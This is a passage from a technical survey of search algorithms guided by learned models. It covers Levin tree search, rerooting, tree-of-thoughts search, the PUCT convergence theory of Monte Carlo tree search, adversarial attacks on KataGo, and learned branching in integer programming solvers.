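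An admissible heuristic h avoids this risk. With η(n) = (g(n) + h(n))/g(n), the score becomes (g(n) + h(n))/π(n). For any solution n* below n, g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n*) and π(n) ≥ π(n*), so no node on the path scores higher than the solution. It follows that η⁺(n*) = 1, the sum is at most 1, and the bound is never worse than with the policy alone. A search guided by a learned policy could therefore use a pattern database for h and keep the full guarantee, whereas with a learned h only the general bound holds.

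Orseau and Lelis call this version PHS_h. A second version, PHS\*, also estimates how far π will fall on the way to the goal. If the steps so far had an average probability of 0.9 and the heuristic estimates that the goal is ten steps away, PHS\* multiplies π by a further 0.9^10. This brings the score closer to its final value at the goal, but the score can be an overestimate even if h is admissible.

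They also prove that no algorithm can improve much on g/π in general. Suppose the start leads to m separate chains, each with a probability. An opponent watches the algorithm search the chains without success, then places the goal just beyond the explored part of the chain with the least effort relative to its probability. The total effort so far is at least the effort spent on that chain divided by its probability. As in Dechter and Pearl's proof for A*, the goal can always be where the algorithm has not yet looked. This is a worst case, and an algorithm with other information may do much better on a particular problem.

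In the experiments, each search trained its own network. It attempted a set of problems with a limited number of expansions, trained the network on the solutions it found, and doubled the limit when it could solve no new problems. The tests used 1,000 problems per puzzle. In one of the puzzles, The Witness, the solver must draw a line that separates coloured cells.

| Search | Sokoban: solved, mean expansions | The Witness | 24-puzzle |
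|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 995, 8,697 | 878, 9,022 | 3, 34,146 |
| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | 1,000, 3,729 | 999, 18,345 | 1,000, 1,990 |
| Levin tree search | 1,000, 2,640 | 1,000, 520 | 9, 39,006 |
| PHS_h | 1,000, 2,130 | 1,000, 408 | 4, 58,692 |
| PHS* | 1,000, 1,522 | 1,000, 782 | 1,000, 2,867 |

Each mean covers only the problems that the search solved. PUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, solved none of the 24-puzzles. Much of the difference on that puzzle came from training. When Levin tree search and PHS_h used the network that PHS* had trained, they solved all 1,000 problems with about 3,200 and 3,000 expansions. But PHS* found longer solutions than weighted A*, averaging 224 moves compared with 130.

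### Training on the bound

The bound on search effort can serve directly as a training loss. For a set of solved problems, the loss is the sum of d/π over their solutions. With a neural network, training may settle in a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss although much better parameters exist.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) uses a simpler policy for which this loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. A context is a small part of the state, such as the colours of two particular pieces of a Rubik's Cube. Each context has its own learned probabilities for the actions. The policy multiplies each action's probabilities across the active contexts, then rescales the products to add up to 1. In one maze example, no context gives any action a probability above 1/3, but several rule out wrong directions, and the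 product gives the right one a probability close to 1.

The loss is convex because −log π is a sum of convex functions of the parameters. The exponential of a convex function is also convex, so 1/π = exp(−log π) is convex, and so is d/π.

| Test problems | Policy | Solved | Mean expansions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Contexts | 100% | 2,132 | 0.12 s |
| | Neural network | 100% | 2,640 | 19.5 s |
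| The Witness | Contexts | 100% | 103 | 0.01 s |
| | Neural network | 100% | 520 | 3.2 s |
| 24-puzzle | Contexts | 100% | 5,667 | 0.24 s |
| | Neural network | 0.9% | 39,006 | 31.1 s |

On Sokoban, the two policies needed similar numbers of expansions, but the policy using contexts was over 100 times faster because contexts take so little computation. The bound covers only the number of expansions, so it does not reflect this difference in speed. On Rubik's Cube, Levin tree search with contexts needed 498 expansions and 16 milliseconds on average, against about 600,000 expansions and 24 seconds for DeepCubeA. However, its solutions were longer, averaging 81.7 moves against DeepCubeA's 21.5.

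Convexity also limits the total loss when the policy learns from one problem after another. If the gradients stay bounded, the total loss after t problems exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by an amount that grows no faster than √t, so the average excess per problem shrinks towards zero. Both totals are calculated on the solutions that the program found. Other parameters might have led it to different solutions with a lower loss, and Orseau and colleagues do not settle that comparison. The guarantee may also not apply exactly to their experiments, which trained in repeated passes over a set of problems. The search bound still holds on a new problem, whatever the policy has learned, but no theorem limits how small π can be there.

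### Rerooting

Even a good policy gives long solutions a very small probability π. Rerooting reduces this problem by letting the search start afresh from promising nodes. Orseau and colleagues illustrate it with a tree of depth 100 in which every node has two children and one of the 2^100 leaves is the goal. At depth 50 there are 1,000 marked nodes, one of which leads to the goal. Finding all the marked nodes takes about 2^50 steps, and so does searching below each one. The total is about 2 × 10^18 steps, compared with 10^30 for the whole tree. Levin tree search gains nothing from the marks because it always computes a node's score from the root of the tree.

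The algorithm √LTS (read "root-LTS") in effect runs a separate Levin tree search from every node it visits. A function called the rerooter gives each of these nodes a weight, which determines how much of the total effort the search from that node gets. To score a node, √LTS takes the node's Levin score counted from each of its ancestors, divides each score by that ancestor's weight, and uses the lowest result.

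The speedup theorem divides the path to the solution into subtasks at any chosen nodes. In its simplest form, the number of expansions is at most

max over subtasks of (W/w) · c

where c is the Levin score of the subtask counted from its first node, w is that node's weight, and W is the total weight of all the nodes expanded before the solution. Only the hardest subtask counts, after dividing by its share of the effort. The bound holds for every way of dividing the path, so the user doesn't need to know the best one.

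For a 50-step solution where each step has probability 0.5, the bound for Levin tree search is about 2 × 10^15 expansions. If the rerooter gives a weight of 1 to the start and to the nodes 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps along the solution, and 0 to everything else, each subtask has a score of about 2,047 and the bound is 5 × 2,047, or roughly 10,000. If the rerooter also gives a weight of 1 to 95 misleading nodes, the bound rises to about 205,000, which is still far below the bound for Levin tree search.

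If the number of misleading nodes is unlimited, the search may never find the solution, because the share of useful nodes can shrink towards zero. In one extreme case, every node has a weight of 1, so a node's lowest score always comes from its parent and equals 1 divided by the probability of the last action. The search can then follow an endless path of actions that each have probability 0.6 and never try an action with probability 0.4.

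Orseau and colleagues prevent this by dividing each weight by the total of all weights so far, including its own. If the weights start out equal, the k-th node gets 1/k. The total of the new weights then grows only logarithmically, and the search effort is at most 1 + ln(total/first) times the Levin bound, where "total" and "first" refer to the original weights. For a million equally weighted nodes, that factor is about 15. With this correction, the rerooter can be any learned model that gives the start a positive weight and keeps the weights within a fixed range.

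### Learned subgoals and learned rerooters

A model can also divide a problem by proposing subgoals, which are states to reach on the way to the goal. Methods that search directly from subgoal to subgoal are often incomplete, because the model may never propose a subgoal that the solution needs, or may propose states that don't exist. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) instead search over the real actions. One network proposes several subgoals, a second gives action probabilities for reaching each, and a third assigns each subgoal a weight. The weighted average of these probabilities is an ordinary policy, so the bounds for Levin tree search and PHS apply to it. Their completeness guarantees also apply if the policy gives every action a positive probability. The solution contains only real actions, even if a nonexistent subgoal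 skews the policy.

The networks can also learn from failed searches. The program groups visited states into clusters with many connections inside and few between them, then trains the networks on paths from one cluster to the next. On a difficult version of BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds and keys, PHS* with subgoals solved all 10,000 training problems in about six hours, while PHS* with an ordinary policy solved 19 in 16 hours.

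Generating subgoals becomes harder as states get more complicated. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, instead use √LTS with three rerooters that don't generate any states:

- The clustering rerooter gives a node a weight of 1 divided by the approximate size of its cluster, so the search puts more effort into newly reached regions.
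- The heuristic rerooter uses exp(−α · h(n)/h(start)), where h is a learned cost estimate and α is a constant.
- The hybrid rerooter adds the two weights.

The hybrid can provably use whichever rerooter is better for each subtask. This multiplies the bound by C + 1, where C is the largest ratio between the two rerooters' total weights. For example, if one total is three times the other, the factor is 4.

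| Mean expansions on test problems | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 195,451 | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
| Clustering rerooter | 131 | 8,803 | 2,579 | 84 |
| Heuristic rerooter | 92 | 2,515 | 2,627 | 55 |
| Hybrid rerooter | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

Levin tree search solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash problems, and every other entry covers a full set. Each search again trained its own networks, so the table reflects training as well as search. Searches that had not finished training by the time limit did much worse in testing. In Sokoban, where the states are less clustered, two of the rerooters did worse than no rerooting. The advantage over subgoals was clearest when Tuero and colleagues filled more of the BoulderDash map with irrelevant dirt. At 30% dirt, PHS* with subgoals solved 11 of 10,000 training problems,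 while the heuristic rerooter still solved 9,995 at 50%.

The √LTS bound holds for these learned weights but can become vacuous. If the network predicts a remaining cost close to 0 almost everywhere, the heuristic rerooter gives nearly every node a weight of 1, and the total weight grows as fast as the number of expansions, in which case the search can follow an endless path. Tuero and colleagues report that the heuristic rerooter sometimes put too much effort into misleading parts of the tree during training, especially in CraftWorld, where a wrong action can make the task impossible. Dividing each weight by the running total would restore the logarithmic limit.

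### Searching over a language model's thoughts

A language model assigns a probability to any text it could write next, so it can serve as a policy without further training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to Tree of Thoughts, where each action is a short piece of reasoning. The program samples up to three next thoughts from a state, removes duplicates, and scores each by its depth divided by the probability of all the text so far. Because these probabilities come with the text, Levin tree search doesn't need the additional queries that the original Tree of Thoughts uses to have the model judge each partial solution.

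Sampling removes most of the tree, possibly including the best continuation. Pendurkar and Sharon therefore prove a weaker bound, that the search reaches a final answer within d/π expansions, where d/π is the lowest value among solutions in the sampled tree. The proof is otherwise the same, since the probabilities of the sampled thoughts still add up to at most 1. Pendurkar and Sharon advise against rescaling these probabilities to add up to exactly 1, because three unlikely thoughts would then look as good as three likely ones from elsewhere in the tree.

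The bound is often too large to be useful, because π is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, the short units of text that a model writes one at a time. Suppose each thought has ten tokens of probability 0.9. An answer after four thoughts then has π = 0.9^40, or about 0.015. The bound is about 270 expansions, but a tree with at most three thoughts per state has at most 121 nodes down to that depth.

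The temperature setting also changes the bound by making the probabilities more or less even. Suppose a model chooses between two actions at each step of a ten-step solution and always gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The original bound is then 32, and halving the temperature raises 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers the bound to 12. But if the model gives the right action only 0.1 at one of the steps, halving the temperature lowers that probability to 0.012 and raises the bound from 284 to about 1,007. Pendurkar and Sharon prove a limit on how fast their bound can rise with temperature when the model favours the right tokens throughout. They describe this limit as general guidance because real problems often have several solutions.

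The larger weakness is that the bound covers any final answer, including a wrong one. The model writes the steps and also decides when it has finished, so the search isn't sound. The experiments compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on small models, with enough queries for depth-first search to reach an answer every time:

| Problems | Model | Correct, Levin tree search | Correct, depth-first search |
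|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| | Qwen 2, 7B | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Sorting five numbers | Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | Llama 3.1, 8B | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.5% | 0.0% |

At this budget, Levin tree search was at least as accurate as the other methods for every combination of problem and model. Depth-first search follows the first branch that looks promising and often reaches a wrong answer, while Levin tree search returns to the alternatives as the branch gets longer and less probable. Beam search was about as accurate as Levin tree search on two-step Blocksworld problems, but it used up its queries too early on longer ones.

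Even so, two thirds of the answers to the two-step problems were wrong. Blocksworld has exact rules, so ordinary code could generate the successors and test for the goal, and the language model would supply only the probability of each action. Every returned plan would then be valid in the formal task, and the bound would apply to correct solutions.

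## Monte Carlo tree search with learned priors and values

Unlike Levin tree search, which needs only a policy, Monte Carlo tree search also uses estimates of each state's value. It is the standard search in programs that learn to play Go, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) and the open-source KataGo. A game-playing program looks for a good next move rather than a low-cost path, so values replace path costs. A state's value is the expected outcome with best play from both sides, on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The usual guarantee is that the search's estimate of this value converges to the true value as the number of simulations grows without limit.

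### From UCT to PUCT

Each simulation starts at the current state, the root, and follows actions down the tree built so far. When it reaches a state outside the tree, the program adds that state, evaluates it, and includes the result in the average for every action on the path. Early programs evaluated a state with a rollout, playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.

The best-known rule for choosing actions inside the tree is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It takes the action a with the highest

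q(a) + c · √(ln N / (1 + n(a)))

Here q(a) is the average result of the action so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has taken it, N is the sum of n(a) over all actions in that state, and c is a constant. The second term, the exploration bonus, shrinks each time the search takes the action and grows slowly while the search takes others, so the search eventually returns to every action.

AlphaZero replaced the rollout with a value network and changed the rule to PUCT:

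q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

The factor π(a), called the prior, is the probability that a policy network gives the action. The two rules can disagree sharply. This is a state with 100 visits and c = 1:

| Action | Visits | Average result | Prior | UCT score | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 0.40 |

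UCT takes C next because it has tried C only once. PUCT takes A again, and if the averages stay the same, it doesn't return to C until the state has had about a thousand visits. This saves a lot of work in Go, which has up to 361 moves in a position, most of them bad.

As Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, AlphaZero's developers described PUCT as a variant of an earlier rule with a theoretical basis, but nobody published a complete proof for PUCT. Its change from √(ln N) to √N appears to have come from experiments.

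### Convergence in the limit

Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that UCT converges to the true value, but *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) describes a gap in their proof. The logarithm in UCT's bonus comes from bandit problems, where a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines whose payouts are independent and drawn from fixed distributions. The chance that a machine's average payout lies far from its mean falls exponentially with the number of plays, so a slowly growing bonus is enough. In a tree, this is true only at the bottom. Higher up, an action's results depend on the search's choices further down, which change as the search gathers results. Large deviations can then be too common for a logarithmic bonus to be enough.

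Shah and colleagues repair the result with a larger bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/√n(a). They search to a fixed depth H and evaluate the states there with any value function. After n simulations, the expected estimate at the root differs from the true value by at most

γ^H · ε₀ + O(1/√n)

The discount factor γ < 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, and ε₀ is the value function's largest error at any state. The proof assumes that each action has a single possible next state, that rewards are bounded, and that each state has a unique best action. It also needs different constants in the bonus at each depth, calculated from the bottom of the tree up. The convergence theorem for a related algorithm in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) has the same requirement, whereas AlphaZero uses the same bonus formula at every depth.

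*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the underlying bandit theorem to actions with random outcomes, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. To set the constants, a user has to estimate the gap in value between the best action and the next best, which is close to what the search is meant to find.

Even where the theorem applies, halving the second term takes four times as many simulations. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls this rate dispiriting and shows that a simpler method converges faster, at order (ln n)/n. That method treats each complete policy as one arm of a multi-armed bandit and has to try every arm at least once. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are already 2^50 policies, so the method's advantage is purely theoretical.

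### Errors in a learned value

Averaging many rollouts reduces their noise because each is a random sample, but a value network returns the same number each time it evaluates the same state, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce its error. The first term of Shah and colleagues' bound, γ^H · ε₀, therefore doesn't depend on n, the number of simulations.

Board games normally have no discounting, so γ = 1 and the term is ε₀, which depth alone doesn't reduce. If every leaf value is within ε of the truth, so is every value one level up, because changing each number in a list by at most ε changes the list's maximum and minimum by at most ε. The same argument applies at each level up to the root. If the network overestimates every leaf by ε, the root's estimate is too high by exactly ε, however deep the tree.

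A uniform error like this wouldn't change the choice of move, but an uneven one can. Suppose move A is really worth 0.6 and move B 0.4, and the network's error is at most 0.15. If it underestimates every position after A by the full 0.15 and overestimates every position after B by the same amount, the search values A at 0.45 and B at 0.55 and plays B. Searching deeper gives the same result as long as the errors persist. Only positions where the game has ended are free of this error, because the program scores them by the rules instead of the network.

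With discounting, each level multiplies the error by γ. For γ = 0.95 and a depth of 20, an error of 0.15 at the leaves becomes 0.05 at the root, which would be small enough for the search to choose correctly between two moves worth 0.6 and 0.4. But discounting also changes the problem, because a win 40 moves away would count for only 0.13, so the program might choose a quick draw instead.

Rare errors can also become common as the search passes values up the tree. If one player chooses among 100 equally good leaves and the network has an independent 1% chance of overestimating each, the highest of the 100 values is too high 63% of the time. In a two-player game, the opponent's choices bias values downward, so the errors partly offset each other.

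### Small priors and a prior of zero

AlphaZero's tree has no fixed depth. It grows by one state per simulation, so in a finite game it eventually contains every ending. If all priors are positive and each action has a single outcome, PUCT converges. An action's bonus grows like √N while it goes unvisited, so the search returns to every action infinitely often. By induction from the endings upwards, each action's average then approaches its true value. Once the averages have settled, the search chooses an action that is worse than the best by Δ only when its bonus makes up most of that gap, which limits it to roughly c√N/Δ visits out of N. This share goes to zero, so the average at each state approaches the value of its best action. The network's estimates also stop mattering, because each enters the averages only once.

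The first step of the argument fails when an action's prior is zero, because its bonus is then always zero. Whether the search ever tries the action depends on the default average the program assigns to untried actions. If that default is lower than the other actions' scores, the search never tries the action, even if it is the only winning move.

Very small priors have nearly the same effect in practice. With a prior of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, PUCT would not return to action C in the table until after about nine million visits. Mixing in a uniform policy, as in Levin tree search, rules out priors of zero. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors during training, but only at the root.

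### The D-chain

A guarantee of convergence in the limit puts no useful bound on how long convergence takes. Coquelin and Munos showed this for UCT in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), using an example called the D-chain. Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to PUCT in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024).

At each of D steps, the search can continue or leave. With D = 20, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for leaving falls by 0.05 per step to 0 at the twentieth. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1. Until the search finds that reward, leaving earlier always looks better.

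Orseau and Munos assume that:

- the prior is 1/2 for both actions everywhere
- q is the plain average of the rewards received
- the search takes the exit when scores are tied
- the search can return to an ending it has already visited.

Let c be the exploration constant multiplied by the prior, so c = 2 means an exploration constant of 4. Consider any state on the chain just before the simulation that finds the reward, and suppose N simulations have passed through it, m of which continued. The exit there pays at least 1/D more than anything the search has found further on. To continue anyway, the search needs a bonus that covers this difference:

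c · √N / (m + 1) ≥ 1/D, so N ≥ (m / cD)²

For D = 20 and c = 2, cD is 40, and dividing both sides by 40² = 1,600 gives

N/1,600 ≥ (m/1,600)²

Each step towards the root therefore squares the number of visits, measured in units of 1,600. Squaring gives no useful bound while that number is below 1, but visits also at least double with each step up, because the action with the lower average needs the larger bonus and so has had no more visits than the exit. Twelve steps above the end of the chain, the count is at least 2^12 = 4,096, which is more than two units. The remaining eight steps each square the number of units, so the root needs at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77.

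In general, the bound is 2^(2^k), where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down. Orseau and Munos report 2^2048 for this example, but their formula gives k = 8 and therefore 2^256. The bound first reaches 2^2048 at D = 24. Both numbers are far too large to be practical, while breadth-first search of a complete binary tree of depth 20 takes about 2^20, or a million, steps. Plain UCT has an even worse bound, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

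The result depends on both the prior and whether the search returns to endings it has already visited. For D = 20, a search that never returns to an ending uses up one exit per simulation and finds the reward on the 21st. If the search does return to endings but the network gives continuing a probability of 0.9 at every step, the same calculation no longer gives a useful bound, because the visits grow too slowly for the squaring to take effect. If the network gives continuing a probability of 0.1, the bound rises above 2^(2^17).

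Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer rules. One uses a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, which limits the total reward lost over n simulations to roughly (1 + √2)^D · √n. However, it samples both actions almost equally near the root for a time exponential in D, even when one branch contains only wins and the other only losses. Another rule avoids some of this work by assuming that leaves in the same branch have similar values.

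Most practical problems are closer to that assumption than to the D-chain, where all the evidence leads the search away from a single excellent leaf. In Go or chess, a strong position usually has many good continuations, so the average of a few of them is informative. A learned value network helps further because it can recognise a promising state long before the search reaches a terminal state. Both advantages disappear in positions that the network consistently misjudges.

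### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found such positions by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network during its search but had no access to the weights.

The resulting strategy leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The value error is close to 1, and it affects nearly every leaf because the ring is still on the board in every line of play that stops before the capture.

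Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits and loses to human amateurs. An expert player on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

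Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to start a small share of training games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns. They attacked each program with a newly trained adversary:

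| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
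| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's training compute at 14% of KataGo's, using a lower estimate for KataGo. The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary it started from.

The defences made attacks harder. Another adversary, trained with 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, all the attacks in the table use some form of ring, and a human can easily learn to stop them. A further adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

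*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later network design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' original adversary, the attack's success probability was 23.91% against this design, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. These games come from a fixed adversary, however, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed adversary is easy. The earlier defences failed when an adversary was trained against the defended program itself.

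### Backing up proved wins

A program can protect part of its result from network errors by keeping proved results separate from estimates. The standard method is MCTS-Solver, which Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito introduced in 2008. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program marks that state as a proved win or loss. It then applies two rules on the way up:

- A state is a proved win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proved loss for the opponent.
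- It is a proved loss if every move leads to a proved win for the opponent.

Suppose the network assigns 0.95 to move A and 0.40 to move B, but the search finds a winning answer to every reply to B. B is a proved win, so the program plays it regardless of the network's estimate for A. The proof depends only on the rules of the game and correct code, so errors in the policy or the value cannot make it false.

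The solver also stops revisiting states whose result it has proved, which removes one of the assumptions behind the D-chain bound. For games with more than two outcomes, a program can keep proved lower and upper limits on each state's value and stop searching the state when the limits are equal.

In a finite game, this also restores completeness. Each simulation ends at a state without a proved result and either adds a new state to the tree or proves a state's result, so the search proves the root's result after finitely many simulations. The search tries even an action with a prior of zero once it has proved that all the others lose. As with greedy search in a finite space, the guarantee holds for any network, but the number of simulations can be as large as the number of nodes in the game tree.

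This limits the method in Go, where most positions are too far from the end of the game for the search to prove a win or loss. Capturing the ring doesn't end the game, so a solver would have no proven result to pass up the tree, and KataGo's choice of move would still depend on its value network.

### Guaranteed improvement on the policy

A more modest guarantee is that search at least improves on the policy network it starts from. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that the share of visits PUCT gives to each action approximates the policy y that maximises

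Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

The first term is the average value of an action drawn from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the prior policy π and is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ falls roughly as c/√N, so the prior matters less as the visit count N grows.

Choosing y = π would incur no penalty and score Σ q(a) · π(a), the prior's average value. The maximising policy scores at least as much after its penalty, so its average value is at least that of the prior. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) shows that this interpretation still holds for a version that runs many simulations in parallel. Weichart uses the same interpretation to derive rules that account for the variance of the results, and these rules matched or outperformed their standard counterparts.

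The approximation is reliable only with enough visits. Suppose four actions have priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first three are worth 0 while the last is worth 1. Sampling an action from the prior has an expected value of 0.1. If untried actions start at 0, PUCT with three simulations never tries the last action, so it plays an action worth 0.

Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the guarantee with any number of simulations. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to log π(a) for each action and searches only the k actions with the highest sums. The action with the very highest sum, a₁, is an exact random draw from π. After evaluating the k actions, the program picks the one that maximises

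noise + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. The chosen action can't have a higher sum of noise and log π than a₁, so it can win only if its q is at least as high. This holds for every draw of the noise, and therefore the chosen action is on average at least as good as one drawn from π. Ju and colleagues used the method to train networks for 19×19 Hex with 32 simulations per move, on a board with 361 cells.

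Both versions of the guarantee measure improvement by q. The new policy is at least as good as the old one if the q-values are exact, but the search can move the policy towards a losing move if they come from a value network that is inaccurate for positions with rings of stones.

### Convergence with approximate priors

Some games have simultaneous moves, such as a pursuit in which both sides steer at once. The best strategy is then usually random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a search has to approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, Becker and Sunberg (2025) prove that such a search converges with learned, imperfect priors.

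They use regret matching in place of PUCT. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by always taking it, and the search plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret so far, if positive. Normally every regret starts at zero. Becker and Sunberg start from a network's predictions, which count as if they came from M earlier rounds. After T real rounds, the average regret is at most

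Δ · √k / √(M + T) + M · (2δ₁ + δ₂) / (M + T)

where Δ is the range of payoffs, k is the number of actions, δ₁ is the largest error in the payoffs used to compute the predicted regrets, and δ₂ is the network's error in predicting them. With M = 64, δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0.1, the second term is 0.05 after 64 rounds and 0.001 after 6,336. Real results gradually outweigh the network's errors, which can't happen to a PUCT prior of zero. The search also plays uniformly at random a small fraction of the time in every state, so it never abandons an action permanently. This forced exploration leaves a small error of its own, which grows with the depth of the search.

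Errors in the value network don't disappear in this way. Becker and Sunberg prove that solving a simultaneous-move state never enlarges the errors in the values below it, but only the discount factor shrinks them. The convergence result also holds only as the amount of search goes to infinity. Their analysis of repeated training assumes that training states come from a fixed distribution, but the version they tested generates them through self-play and has no such guarantee.

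In one pursuit game, starting from exact regrets reduced the distance from equilibrium by 40% compared with starting from zero. Starting from predicted regrets still helped with errors of up to 0.1 but did harm at 0.2. In matches with 50 simulations per move, the value network provided most of the benefit, raising the average payoff against an unguided search by 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Adding the regret predictions gained only 0.05 against the version with the value network alone, and only when the predictions were given very little weight.

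## Learned choices in provers, SAT solvers and integer programming

Integer programming solvers, SAT solvers and automated theorem provers contain choices that affect how long a search takes but not whether its answer is correct. Researchers have trained models to make these choices, where a model's errors do less harm than in a Go program, in which an error in the value network can lead directly to a losing move. How much of the solver's or prover's guarantee survives depends mainly on whether the model only orders the search steps or can also remove some of them.

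### Integer programming

An integer program is the problem of finding the best values of some variables under linear constraints, where some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while items B and C weigh 5 kg each and are worth 7 each. Each item has a variable that is 1 if the item goes into the bag and 0 if it doesn't.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, leaving a linear program it can solve quickly. The best fractional answer is all of A and four fifths of B, worth 15.6. No whole-number selection can be worth more, so the relaxation gives an optimistic bound, as an admissible heuristic does in A*.

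Because B is fractional, the solver branches on it, creating one subproblem that leaves B out and another that includes it. Every real selection belongs to one of the two, so branching never loses a solution. The solver then treats each subproblem the same way. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) lists the three cases in which the solver may close a subproblem: the relaxation has no solution, the relaxation can't improve on the best solution found so far, or the relaxed solution is already whole. When no subproblem is left, the best solution found is optimal. In this example, it is B and C, worth 14.

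This argument works for any choice of fractional variable, so a model can make the choice safely. In practice, strong branching gives the smallest trees. It solves both subproblem relaxations for every candidate variable and picks the variable that improves the bound most, so a single decision among 100 candidates requires solving 200 linear programs. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to imitate strong branching with much less computation. The network's input is a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a constraint, so the same network can handle problems of any size. On large problems, it improved on the expert-designed rules in SCIP, an open-source solver.

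More recent work changes how the branching rule is found or written but leaves the exact part of the solver the same. *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, and *LLM4Branch* (2026) uses a language model to find a rule in the form of an executable program.

A bad branching rule can still make the search tree much larger. Suppose the aim is to choose as many items as possible from k groups of three, where each pair of items in a group has a constraint that allows at most one of the two. There is also a 0-1 variable y that must satisfy 2y = 1, so the problem has no solution. In the linear relaxation, y and all the items have the value 1/2. A solver that branches on y first finishes after three nodes, because neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the equation. A solver that first branches on one item from each group creates 2^k subproblems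 and can't rule out any of them until it branches on y. For k = 20, its tree has about 4.2 million nodes. Both solvers correctly report that there is no solution.

A real solver would detect this equation before searching, but early mistakes can also lengthen the search in less obvious cases. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) studies problems that strong branching solves with 2n + 1 nodes, and compares strong branching with a policy that differs from it only in the first k levels of the tree.

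Like an anytime search, a solver that stops early can still give a bound on how far its best solution is from the optimum. A bad branching rule may make this bound much looser for the same running time, but the bound is still correct.

### When a model fixes variables

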